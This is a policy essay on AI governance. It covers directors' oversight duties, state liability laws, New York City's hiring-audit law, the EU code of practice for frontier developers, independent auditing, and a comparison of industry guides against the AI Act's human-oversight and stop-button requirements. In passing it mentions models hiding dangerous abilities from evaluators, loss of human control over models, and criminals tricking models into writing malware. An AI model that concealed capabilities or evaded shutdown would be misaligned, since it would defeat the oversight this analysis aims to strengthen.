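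Under the business judgment rule, courts usually do not second-guess decisions that directors made honestly and on an informed basis. South African lawyers already warn that directors may lose this protection if they hand a decision to an AI model or simply adopt its output as their own (Davison, 2026, *AI in the boardroom*).

The best-known law on directors' oversight comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Under the 1996 Caremark decision, directors there can be liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for bringing serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore the information it provides. Shareholders rarely win, because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. But in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the state's supreme court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused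 a deadly listeria outbreak. Food safety was central to the business, but the board had no committee for it and no regular process for hearing about it.

An AI guide could help either side when shareholders sue directors. A shareholder could cite it to show that the risk was widely known, and a director could cite the quarterly reports that the board began to receive after reading it. But the guide will probably not decide the outcome on its own. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the stock exchange guidance on cybersecurity that the shareholders cited was not binding law. Directors who breach a statute or ignore an explicit regulatory requirement face much more legal risk than those who ignore an institute's handbook.

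Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that the EU's AI Act will change the context in which courts judge directors. They say courts defer to directors because the directors made the decision themselves, even if badly. That reason weakens when an opaque system largely determines the result. The Act does not regulate boards, but it requires companies to keep records, anticipate risks and put people in charge of high-risk systems, which creates expectations about proper oversight. They do not want to add new duties or abolish the business judgment rule. They think deference remains justified where AI informs directors' judgement, but not where it replaces it.

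They also see a danger in their own argument. If courts look for evidence of oversight, companies will produce documents, which may replace judgement. Edelman found a similar pattern with equal-opportunity offices.

A sceptic could reply that directors have always depended on things they don't fully understand, such as complex financial models, and that courts have let them rely on competent specialists. Some participants in Dotto's roundtables thought directors must understand AI well enough to question it, while others thought expert advisers and good assurance would be enough. All of them rejected passive reliance, and a court may not need to go further than that. Judges will have few chances to settle the matter under the AI Act soon, because its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

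### Protecting companies that follow a framework

Legislators can reward companies for following guidance instead of threatening penalties. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that suffers a data breach can defend itself against certain lawsuits by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as those of NIST or ISO. The company has to prove this, unlike a provider with a presumption of conformity in the EU.

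Texas has applied the idea to AI. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and bans certain uses, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through methods such as adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. This is better than protecting any company that has adopted a framework, because the company has to look for problems to benefit. But the Act mostly covers intentional misuse, so the defence will not matter to a company whose carelessly tested system harms people by accident.

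Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, went further and required companies that use AI in important decisions about people to take reasonable care. It offered a defence to those that followed NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and also found and fixed their violations. In 2025, legislators postponed the date the Act would take effect. Such a defence is useful only while the duty remains in force, so a company should check the current law before paying for a compliance programme to qualify for one.

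These laws disadvantage people harmed by a company that followed the framework. That can be fair if the framework reduces harm overall, but a legislature that protects holders of a management-system certificate may be protecting companies whose products nobody has tested. A safer law would limit the defence to punitive damages, as Connecticut did for data breaches in 2021, so that victims could still recover their losses. A legislature should also name the version of the framework it means, or provide for regular review, because otherwise a private committee could change the scope of the defence by revising its text.

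### Buyers and insurers

Public buyers can act without new legislation. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on some contracts, especially those that involve personal data, to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate in five basic security controls. A department could similarly require suppliers of AI systems to provide test results and report incidents. But small suppliers may not be able to afford to comply, and a department without technical staff may check only that suppliers have submitted the documents.

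Insurers have a direct interest in their customers' controls, and small British firms that gain Cyber Essentials certification can receive some cyber insurance with it. For AI, insurers lack the long claims record they would need to learn which controls work, and they can protect themselves more simply by excluding the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. An exclusion may make a company more careful, since the company then bears the loss itself, but it doesn't spread a particular association's guidance.

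### When silence can mean compliance

New York City tried a disclosure requirement backed by fines. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify the candidates.

The audit centres on a simple ratio:

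impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant might then cite that ratio in a lawsuit under other laws.

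For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some used no such tool and the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision. An employer that keeps a recruiter in the process can decide that the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer has nothing to disclose or is hiding something.

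The state comptroller's review, published in December 2025, found that enforcement had the same problem. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Applicants who never get a notice do not know that a tool was involved, so they have no reason to complain. Fines were capped at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day could count as a separate violation.

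Higher fines alone would not have helped much, because the city could not tell whom to fine. It could have required every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses software to rank or reject applicants, and to explain why any such tool falls outside the law. Inspectors could then have started with the employers that had not answered and checked a sample of the "no" answers against the software those employers had bought.

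## Reaching the companies that build frontier models

New York City could not tell which employers its hiring law covered. Rule-makers can easily identify frontier developers, because very few companies can afford to build the most capable models and those companies are well known. But these companies know more about their products than any association does, and they make the most important decisions before any customer is involved.

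Frontier developers also have different risks to manage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces unofficially in full, tells developers of the most advanced models to consider four risks in every case. These are helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Directors' handbooks and COSO's guidance offer little help here because they deal mostly with a company's own use of AI, and a bank that limits what its own agent may do cannot stop a stranger from using the same model to design a virus.

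### Why a large membership adds little

Suppose a dozen companies build frontier models and each has nine directors. Even if all 108 directors belonged to the National Association of Corporate Directors, they would make up less than half a percent of its roughly 23,000 members, so anyone writing a handbook for the whole membership would sensibly write it for everyone else. The IAPP has a similar problem. It advertises more than 160 local chapters in 70 countries, and at most a dozen of them could be the home chapter of a frontier developer.

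Guides also work by averages. If a good guide persuades 5% of companies to adopt a practice, then 250 out of 5,000 companies will change. Out of 12 companies, the expected number is 0.6, and the chance that none of them changes is:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

Even a guide with a 90% chance of persuading each company would probably not persuade them all:

0.90¹² ≈ 0.28

Improving the average helps with problems like misread invoices, but it is much less reassuring when a single careless developer could cause a disaster. These calculations also assume that each company decides independently, but frontier developers watch one another closely. They may well move together, and could as easily become less cautious as more cautious.

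Having few companies to oversee also helps the regulator. An official who spent two days at each of twelve companies every quarter would use 96 working days a year, less than half of one person's time. The European Commission (2025) notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers. The regulator can therefore supply reach, one of the four capacities that Abbott and his co-authors name, by itself. It still needs an intermediary with expertise and independence, which is harder to find.

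### Borrowing the internal auditors' model

Frontier developers have adopted ideas from the IIA, the internal auditors' association, without having to join it. The IIA based its Three Lines Model on an older scheme called the Three Lines of Defense. The first line is the managers who run an activity and manage its risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff who support and challenge those managers, and the third is internal audit. A board or similar body oversees all three and, according to the IIA, is ultimately accountable. IIA Netherlands' *Important update Three Lines Model* explains that the IIA (2020) dropped the word "defense" because decisions about risk are also decisions about opportunities. The updated model also covers outside providers of assurance, according to Accounting Today's *IIA updates Three Lines Model to stress risk management and governance*.

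In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposed that AI companies use the three lines model because it was often unclear who was responsible for managing risk in them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests who could fill each role. The first line is the research team, under the head of research. The second line, under a chief risk officer, can include the legal, technical safety and security teams. Internal audit is again the third. The first line reports to the chief executive, and the other two report to the board or its committees.

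Commitment 8 of the EU code has much the same structure but does not use the IIA's name for it. It divides responsibility for "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from the most capable models) into four parts.

| Responsibility in the code | Who holds it at a large developer | Nearest part of the Three Lines Model |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | A board committee, or an independent council or board | Governing body |
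| **Ownership** | Executives who run research or products | First line |
| **Support and monitoring** | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
| **Assurance** | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Third line and external providers |

A developer that allocates the four responsibilities in this way is presumed to have met this part of the code. Smaller companies may give oversight to one board member, and their board can review the risk process periodically instead of setting up an internal audit function.

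Suppose tests before a launch show that a new model is far more useful to someone making a biological weapon than the previous one. The head of research is responsible for reducing that risk. The chief risk officer carries out or checks the risk assessment. Internal audit tells the board whether the company followed its safety framework, and the board committee oversees the whole process.

The code is stricter about conflicts of interest than the IIA model it is based on. The IIA lets organisations blend the first two lines, but under the code the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The code also requires management to oversee the resources for these roles, including computing power, which is useful because safety tests compete with training for the same chips. The code focuses on harm to the public, whereas the IIA's model and COSO's guidance start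 from an organisation's own objectives.

However, the executive responsible for monitoring has no veto under Commitment 8. If the chief risk officer wants to delay a launch and the head of research does not, each company decides for itself who wins. Assurance is also weak, because an internal auditor can confirm that the company ran its tests for the planned number of days, but few could judge whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous ability the model was hiding.

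### The Commission's study and its checklist

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what developers should do first. It analyses the text's wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which allocates the four responsibilities, because that measure most needed clarification. It sets priorities for all three measures but gives a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1.

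Starting there makes sense because an official can quickly check names and reporting lines. But the other two measures determine whether the people named can do their jobs. Measure 8.2 covers their resources, and Measure 8.3 covers "risk culture". The code's examples of risk culture include staff who feel able to raise concerns and reporting channels that people use. To assess both, officials could ask how much computing time the safety team requested and received in the past year, how often the monitoring executive objected to a release, and what happened after each objection.

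METR (2025), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a template safety framework based on the code, which developers can adopt. It has sections on responsibilities and outside assessors, and anyone may copy it without permission. The template could save a small developer weeks of drafting, but a regulator who receives the same paragraphs from several companies will learn little about how any of them works.

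It is unclear how much developers would have to change to follow the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Yet the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most measures in a draft of the code. Both may be right, because a company can describe a practice in a policy long before carrying it out as thoroughly as the code requires.

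### The companies' own forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It has published technical reports on assessing dangerous capabilities, reducing the risks from them and using outside assessors. It also runs a fund for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

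The Forum has expertise that other associations lack, because it can draw on the people who build the models. But the companies whose conduct is in question also pay for the Forum, supply many of its experts and decide what it works on, so the intermediary and the target are almost the same. None of the six companies is Chinese, and a developer that finds the Forum's methods too demanding can stay outside.

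The Forum's reports describe methods that members are free to use or ignore. No outsider checks whether members follow the reports, and a member that does not follow one does not have to tell a regulator. The Forum therefore demands even less than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which bound its members to a set of codes, at least on paper.

The Forum is a better choice for sharing information. If one developer discovers how criminals are tricking its model into writing malicious software, a warning helps all its rivals, and they will heed it without the threat of sanctions. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that competitors who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a third party between them. A regulator could ask to receive the same warnings, but it should not treat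 the Forum's reports as the definition of good practice, because it would then be judging the companies by a standard they wrote themselves.

### What the law now requires on outside review

The EU code goes furthest on outside review, but it is voluntary, and a developer that signs it can still be in breach of the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. It must also give them enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse their test runs.

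Zacherl's copy of the appendix also includes the two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint a qualified evaluator. In that case it must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the gap in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

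The second exception depends on who counts as "qualified", and the developer makes that judgement first. The AI Office is therefore working on a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop in July 2026 where experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal and suggested clearer criteria, including for financial independence. The AI Office chose participants partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some of them may later be scored under the system they commented on. This was probably unavoidable with so few experts available, but it is a reason to publish the criteria and the scores.

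Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena 2026, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It therefore no longer has to rely on evaluators whom developers choose. Three weeks after gaining these powers, it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

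The AI Office also needs the expertise to use these powers. The think tank GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that developers evaluate biological risk with different methods, baselines and formats, which makes their results hard to compare. Uuk summarises an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Martino Lena argues that developers also make judgements that nobody requires them to disclose as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has suggested putting EU safety teams inside the companies. That would let officials see much more of the companies' work, though a small team that works among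 a company's staff for years could come to share the company's views.

American law requires less. As enacted, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and they can report that none were. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state's law, as enacted, requires a developer to hire an outside auditor.

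Outside review also depends on what a company's staff may tell the reviewer. The EU code treats not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but a private evaluator is not an authority. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and the company and the researchers disagree about why, including what part contact with an outside evaluator played.

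### Auditing the developer as a whole

Financial auditors see confidential records that investors do not, and publish a conclusion that investors can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for frontier developers. Independent auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

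They argue for auditing the whole company because testing one model can miss important risks. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before release, or never release it, and an outsider who tests only public products will not see it. Ball also prefers to regulate companies, partly because developers now update their models so often that any legal definition of "the model" soon goes out of date.

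Audits would have four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in the result. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation, and at the top level they can rule out significant deception by the company. For example, a developer might claim that nobody can copy its model without two people's approval. An auditor with little access might read the policy and interview the head of security, while one with more access could inspect the logs or try to copy a file with only one approval.

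Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as the minimum for every frontier developer. They want the few companies with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more access to confidential information and a broader company assessment. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so auditors cannot yet rule out deception by a developer. A rule-maker who requires "an independent audit" without naming a level will probably get the cheapest version.

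Audit results can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer apply. Slow-moving subjects such as governance would get periodic reviews, while a new release or serious incident would trigger another audit. The annual audits behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be too infrequent to keep up with these changes.

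To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees American financial auditors. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying for audits.

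The payment problem is worse here than in financial auditing. If four audit firms shared twelve developers equally, each would have three clients, and a firm that upset one could lose a third of its income from this work. An overseer that can punish lenient auditors helps, but they would still have good reason to avoid upsetting clients. The experiment in Gujarat suggests it would be better for a public body to assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund. With so few companies, this would be easy to administer.

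Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that might do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their experience is a reason to take the technical advice seriously, but they also have an interest in the demand for audits. Existing professional associations have more to contribute to auditing than to persuading developers. The paper calls for an accreditation programme with several tiers of certificate, and bodies such as the IIA know how to run exams, keep registers and discipline members, though they would need model evaluators to write the technical parts.

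### Private regulators with a public licence

A more ambitious idea is to let private bodies do much of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators but could choose which. Governments would not need to hire all the experts themselves, and competition would encourage the regulators to find better and cheaper methods.

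In Ball's version, a developer could either remain under ordinary law or join a government-authorised private body, which would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete, arguing that nobody yet knows which approach works best and that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly.

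The obvious objection is that companies may choose the most lenient regulator, which would force its competitors to relax their rules to keep their clients. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before 2008, and Kruck warned that more competition could strengthen it. Supporters reply that the government remains in charge of the private regulators. Hadfield and Clark would have the government check whether the regulators achieve the required outcomes and withdraw the licences of those that don't. Ball's proposal also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

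The reply is convincing when a regulator can measure outcomes often, as it can with pollution or workplace injuries. Disasters caused by frontier models should be rare, so a private regulator could do a poor job for years without anyone noticing. Suppose one body has three careful clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a lax competitor has three clients with a 2% chance each. Over five years, the chance that each body has a clean record is:

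careful body: 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86

lax body: 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

The lax regulator's clients are twice as dangerous, but about three times out of four it would have no accident to explain when its licence came up for renewal. A government that licenses private regulators would therefore have to examine near misses, repeat some of the regulators' tests and occasionally inspect the developers itself. For this it would need many of the experts that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

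Another problem is that Ball's offer of legal protection covers misuse, which includes some of the worst harms a model could enable. Someone injured by a criminal who used a model might have no claim against its developer, even if the private body had been lenient. One remedy would be for all of a body's clients to lose their protection if the government revoked that body's licence. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency, and to complain if a rival's carelessness put their own protection at risk.

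In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see a similar risk in the EU's system, where developers' discretion and industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. They also doubt that governments have the technical staff to supervise such arrangements. For now, a government that wants outside review would do better to require audits of a specified level and assign the auditors itself. It could let private regulators compete later, once its own staff can judge their quality.

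## Checking what survived the translation

An auditor can confirm that a company followed a guide. But if the guide left out half of what the rule-maker wanted, a clean audit is little evidence that the company met the original expectation. Someone has to compare the guide with the rule-maker's text. This takes a day or so, needs no access to any company, and can begin as soon as an association publishes a draft.

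### A five-part comparison

An expectation can have up to five elements: an actor, an action, a threshold, evidence, and a deadline. Suppose a regulator tells hospitals to report every AI error that injures a patient, on a set form, within ten days. The hospital is the actor, reporting is the action, injury is the threshold, the form is the evidence, and ten days is the deadline.

Whoever makes the comparison copies each element from the public text, looks for it in the association's text, and gives it one of four marks:

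- **Kept:** a company that followed the association's text would also satisfy this element.
- **Weakened:** a company could follow the association's text and still fall short.
- **Dropped:** the association's text has nothing on it.
- **Added:** the association goes further than the public text.

If a hospital association advises its members to "consider timely reporting of significant AI issues", the advice still identifies who should act. But "consider" makes reporting optional, "significant" lets each hospital decide which issues qualify, and "timely" weakens the deadline. The advice also no longer specifies the form of the report.

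The comparison should start from the rule itself, since a summary may already have lost something. Many rules lack a threshold or a form of evidence to begin with, so a gap in an association's guidance doesn't always mean the association dropped something. A keyword search is a quick first step, but someone must then read the surrounding passages and look for the same idea in other words. A second person should mark the texts separately. If the two disagree, the public wording may be ambiguous.

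The marks measure how much two texts differ. They don't prove that an association misread a rule, because the association may never have tried to translate it.

### Following the stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Where "appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, intervene in the system's operation, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, explains in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) that the article gives providers duties of design and information, and deployers duties in operation.

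The table compares the article with four documents. Only the draft European standard is meant to translate it. Each of the other columns shows how much of the article a company would learn from that document alone.

| Element of Article 14 | Draft standard EN 18229-3 | ISO/IEC 42001 control | COSO's 2026 guidance | Australian directors' guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor:** the provider, so that named people can oversee the system | Kept | Weakened: any organisation that adopts the control | Weakened: the owner of each AI tool | Weakened: the board and management |
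| **Action:** intervene, or stop the system safely | Kept | Weakened: override its decisions | Weakened: review, block or roll back | Weakened: "intervene where necessary" |
| **Threshold:** appropriate and proportionate to the risk | Added: a reaction time | Weakened: the company's own objectives | Weakened: risk to the company's objectives | Weakened: the company's risk appetite |
| **Evidence:** technical documentation and instructions, under other articles | Kept, with tests for automation bias added | Weakened: documented objectives | Added: logs and override rates | Weakened: logs of agents' actions |
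| **Deadline:** before sale, from December 2027 for most systems | Left to the law | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

The draft standard keeps the most. DIN publishes the draft's contents list for free as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and sells the full draft from €105.20. The list has separate headings for functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output, and one for "safe state transition", which corresponds to the stop button. The committee also added headings on how quickly people must be able to react and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

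Two other headings could weaken the duty, depending on the final wording. One covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as a system that balances an electricity grid and may act in milliseconds. A sensible clause would require the provider to find another safeguard, while a loose one would excuse the provider. The other heading covers reviews after the event, which come too late to stop a harmful action. Whether they are enough depends on which systems may rely on them.

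The comparison also depends on the version of the standard. In February 2026, VDE still expected part 1 to cover human oversight. DIN gives 29 May as the start date for the separate part 3 and took comments on the draft until 7 October. Anyone who repeats this comparison should use the adopted text.

ISO/IEC 42001 has no control that closely matches Article 14. The nearest one requires a company to identify and document its objectives for using AI responsibly. The guidance attached to that control suggests using human reviewers who can override the system's decisions, but doesn't describe a way to halt the system. A certified company may also leave the control out if it can justify the omission. ISO and the IEC have drafted separate advice on oversight, *Information technology* (2025), which may go further. But because it is guidance, a certifier could not refuse a certificate to a company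 that ignored it.

COSO's guidance uses the word "override" four times and "rollback" five times, but never describes a way for a person to stop a running system. All four uses of "override" concern records, rates or trends, which implies that staff can override the system. "Rollback" means a return to an earlier version or setting, which fixes a faulty update but may take too long when an agent is sending out wrong payments.

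Emett and colleagues do suggest blocking an action when the model's confidence falls below an acceptable level. That is a useful control, but the model's own score determines when a person gets involved, whereas with the stop button in Article 14 the person decides. They also warn that generative AI can be "confidently wrong", and this control would not block a confident error.

Another of their controls could slow down an emergency stop. In their example of an agent that posts accounting entries automatically, any change to the posting threshold needs approval from several people, so a dishonest employee can't loosen the control alone. But if raising the threshold is the only way to halt the agent, a clerk who notices a run of false entries on a Friday evening has to find the approvers first. A company can avoid the problem by letting one person stop the agent and requiring several people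 to restart it.

In the Australian guide, the AICD mentions intervention when it restates the government's six practices, the last of which is human control, "including the ability to intervene where necessary". The glossary also includes intervening in its definition of human oversight. The words "stop", "halt", "override" and "shut down" do not appear in the guide.

The practical parts of the guide also offer nothing to help someone who sees an AI agent doing damage. The AICD lists three common controls for agents: a documented risk appetite for the tasks an agent may perform, limits on what it can read or change, and logs of what it did. The first two apply before the agent acts and the third afterwards. Yet the AICD explains why help is needed in the moment, since agents may run around the clock and their errors may compound before anyone deals with them.

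The guide comes closest to giving boards a stop function in its advice on suppliers, where it suggests finding out what fallback exists if a system fails. This is useful because managers will hesitate to switch off a system that handles every customer call unless they have another way to answer the phones.

### Looking for severe risks

The second expectation is that developers assess severe risks, including loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains all five elements. Under the code, a signatory that builds one of the most advanced models must assess the four risks it specifies, decide whether they are acceptable, and report its reasoning to the AI Office before release.

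The table shows how often five likely search terms appear in three of the guides that companies use.

| Search term | Australian directors' guide | COSO's 2026 guidance | King V code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Catastrophic** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Frontier** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Severe** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Systemic** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

COSO's guidance uses "severe" for the effect of overlooking risks in certain types of AI, and "systemic" for small mistakes that spread through a company's processes. Neither of these two hits concerns the public risks in the EU code, so by this test all three documents drop all five elements. But a word search can miss an idea that goes by another name, so the nearest passages also need reading.

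The AICD warns that an agent might do something its owner did not intend or authorise. This is a small-scale loss of control within one company's systems. The guide lists AI-powered cyberattacks and misinformation at scale as examples of malicious use, which overlap with two of the code's four risks. It does not cover weapons. It names Anthropic and Google as model suppliers, and its example of what might be wrong with a supplier's model is bias or incomplete data. In the foreword, the minister mentions Australia's new AI Safety Institute, which tests and monitors emerging AI capabilities. A director could reasonably conclude that the government is dealing with the largest risks.

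COSO's guidance comes closest in its passage on fraud. Emett and colleagues write that agents can introduce "excessive agency", or more power to act than the task needs. They present this mainly as something a fraudster could exploit. An auditor who follows the guidance would check whether an outsider could hijack the agent, but might not ask whether the agent could cause harm without being hijacked.

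King V is the broadest of the three. The Institute of Directors in South Africa wants board members to take responsibility for their organisation's effects on society and future generations, and to anticipate and prevent negative impacts. The code covers developing technology as well as buying it, so a developer's board that took these practices seriously would have to think about severe risks. However, the code gives no guidance on what to test or when a model is too dangerous to release. For bought technology, King V recommends setting minimum requirements for the assurance that suppliers provide on their controls over significant risks. A large buyer could use that practice to ask a developer about its safety tests, although the code does not suggest this.

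### Why the same things disappear

Three changes recur in these texts, and the most important is that harm to other people becomes risk to the company. Article 14 exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas COSO's guidance starts from the organisation's objectives. The AICD devotes a passage to AI's human impact and tells boards to ask "We can, but should we?" But in advising boards on jobs, it cites the potential for "disruption and reputational risk".

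Associations have good reasons to write this way. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, and auditors test whether a company meets its objectives. Members are also more likely to act on a risk to themselves. This becomes a problem when the risk to the company differs from the risk to other people, as when a bank wrongly refuses loans at little cost to itself.

Translating expectations into company practice need not remove their public purpose. King V's test for human override, for example, includes the risk to stakeholders. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of EN 18286, has explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an annex on consulting people about those rights. CEN-CENELEC had to keep the public purpose because the Commission would otherwise have had grounds not to cite the standard. The South African institute that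 publishes King V had no such pressure, so an association can also keep the purpose by choice.

The second change replaces a threshold with a question. The AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The AICD suggests that directors ask whether their risk framework distinguishes high-risk from low-risk applications. A company can answer yes even if it classes its recruitment software as low-risk. An association that writes for every industry would struggle to define high-risk uses itself, but it could reprint the Act's list and ask which of those uses the company has.

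Translation can also turn a required outcome into a required document. Article 14 is about what a person can do to a running system, but the matching texts call for documented objectives, a documented risk appetite and logs. Documents are easy to check and remain when staff leave, and without them an auditor could not tell whether a stop function had ever worked. Edelman's research on employment law shows how such documents can come to be treated as compliance. The simplest protection is to require the record of a test, because a company can't produce one without running the test.

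Associations leave out deadlines for a more innocent reason, because they have no power to set them and legislators move them. If the AICD's guide had given 2 August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk duties, it would have been wrong within weeks.

Associations also add detail. COSO's guidance covers the recording of prompts, model versions and approvals in far more detail than Article 14 does. Those additions make it easier to investigate a failure, and a comparison that counted only losses would miss them.

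### Does a deployer's board need a different text?

An association could defend dropping the severe-risk expectation from a deployer's handbook by saying that deployers cannot act on it. The board of a supermarket chain has no way to find out whether a language model could evade human control. A page on the subject would take the board's time from risks it can manage, or encourage it to file a statement that it had "considered" the matter. The EU code applies directly to the few companies that can run the tests.

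The defence works for most of the severe-risk expectation, but a deployer's board still has a role if a developer finds a serious problem after release. The company needs to hear about it, decide quickly whether to stop using the model, and have something to use instead. The AICD already covers incident reports from vendors and fallback arrangements. Adding one question would connect these to the larger risk: "If our supplier told us tonight that its model was unsafe, who could switch it off, and what would we use tomorrow?"

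The defence is much weaker for Article 14. Providers have to build the stop function, but deployers' staff use it. They can't press a button they don't know about, and they may not dare to if nobody has told them they are allowed. A deployer's board therefore needs a different and stronger text that covers who may stop each system and whether those people have practised.

### What a development team did with the Act

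Even when a text is accurate, the people who build the system still have to put it into practice. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a German-led study, examines that step at one AI start-up, which makes software to support training and work in industry. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer. The start-up had about ten people in development and related jobs and was already certified to ISO/IEC 42001. None of its products counted as high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare.

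Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos worked directly from the law, without an association's guide. They reduced the relevant articles to 14 requirements, leaving out those that mainly concerned company leadership or outside verification. In November 2025, eight staff spent 90 minutes on the list, the most time the leadership would pay for. In small groups, they noted what they already did about each requirement and proposed next steps. The whole group then placed each proposal on a chart of impact against effort.

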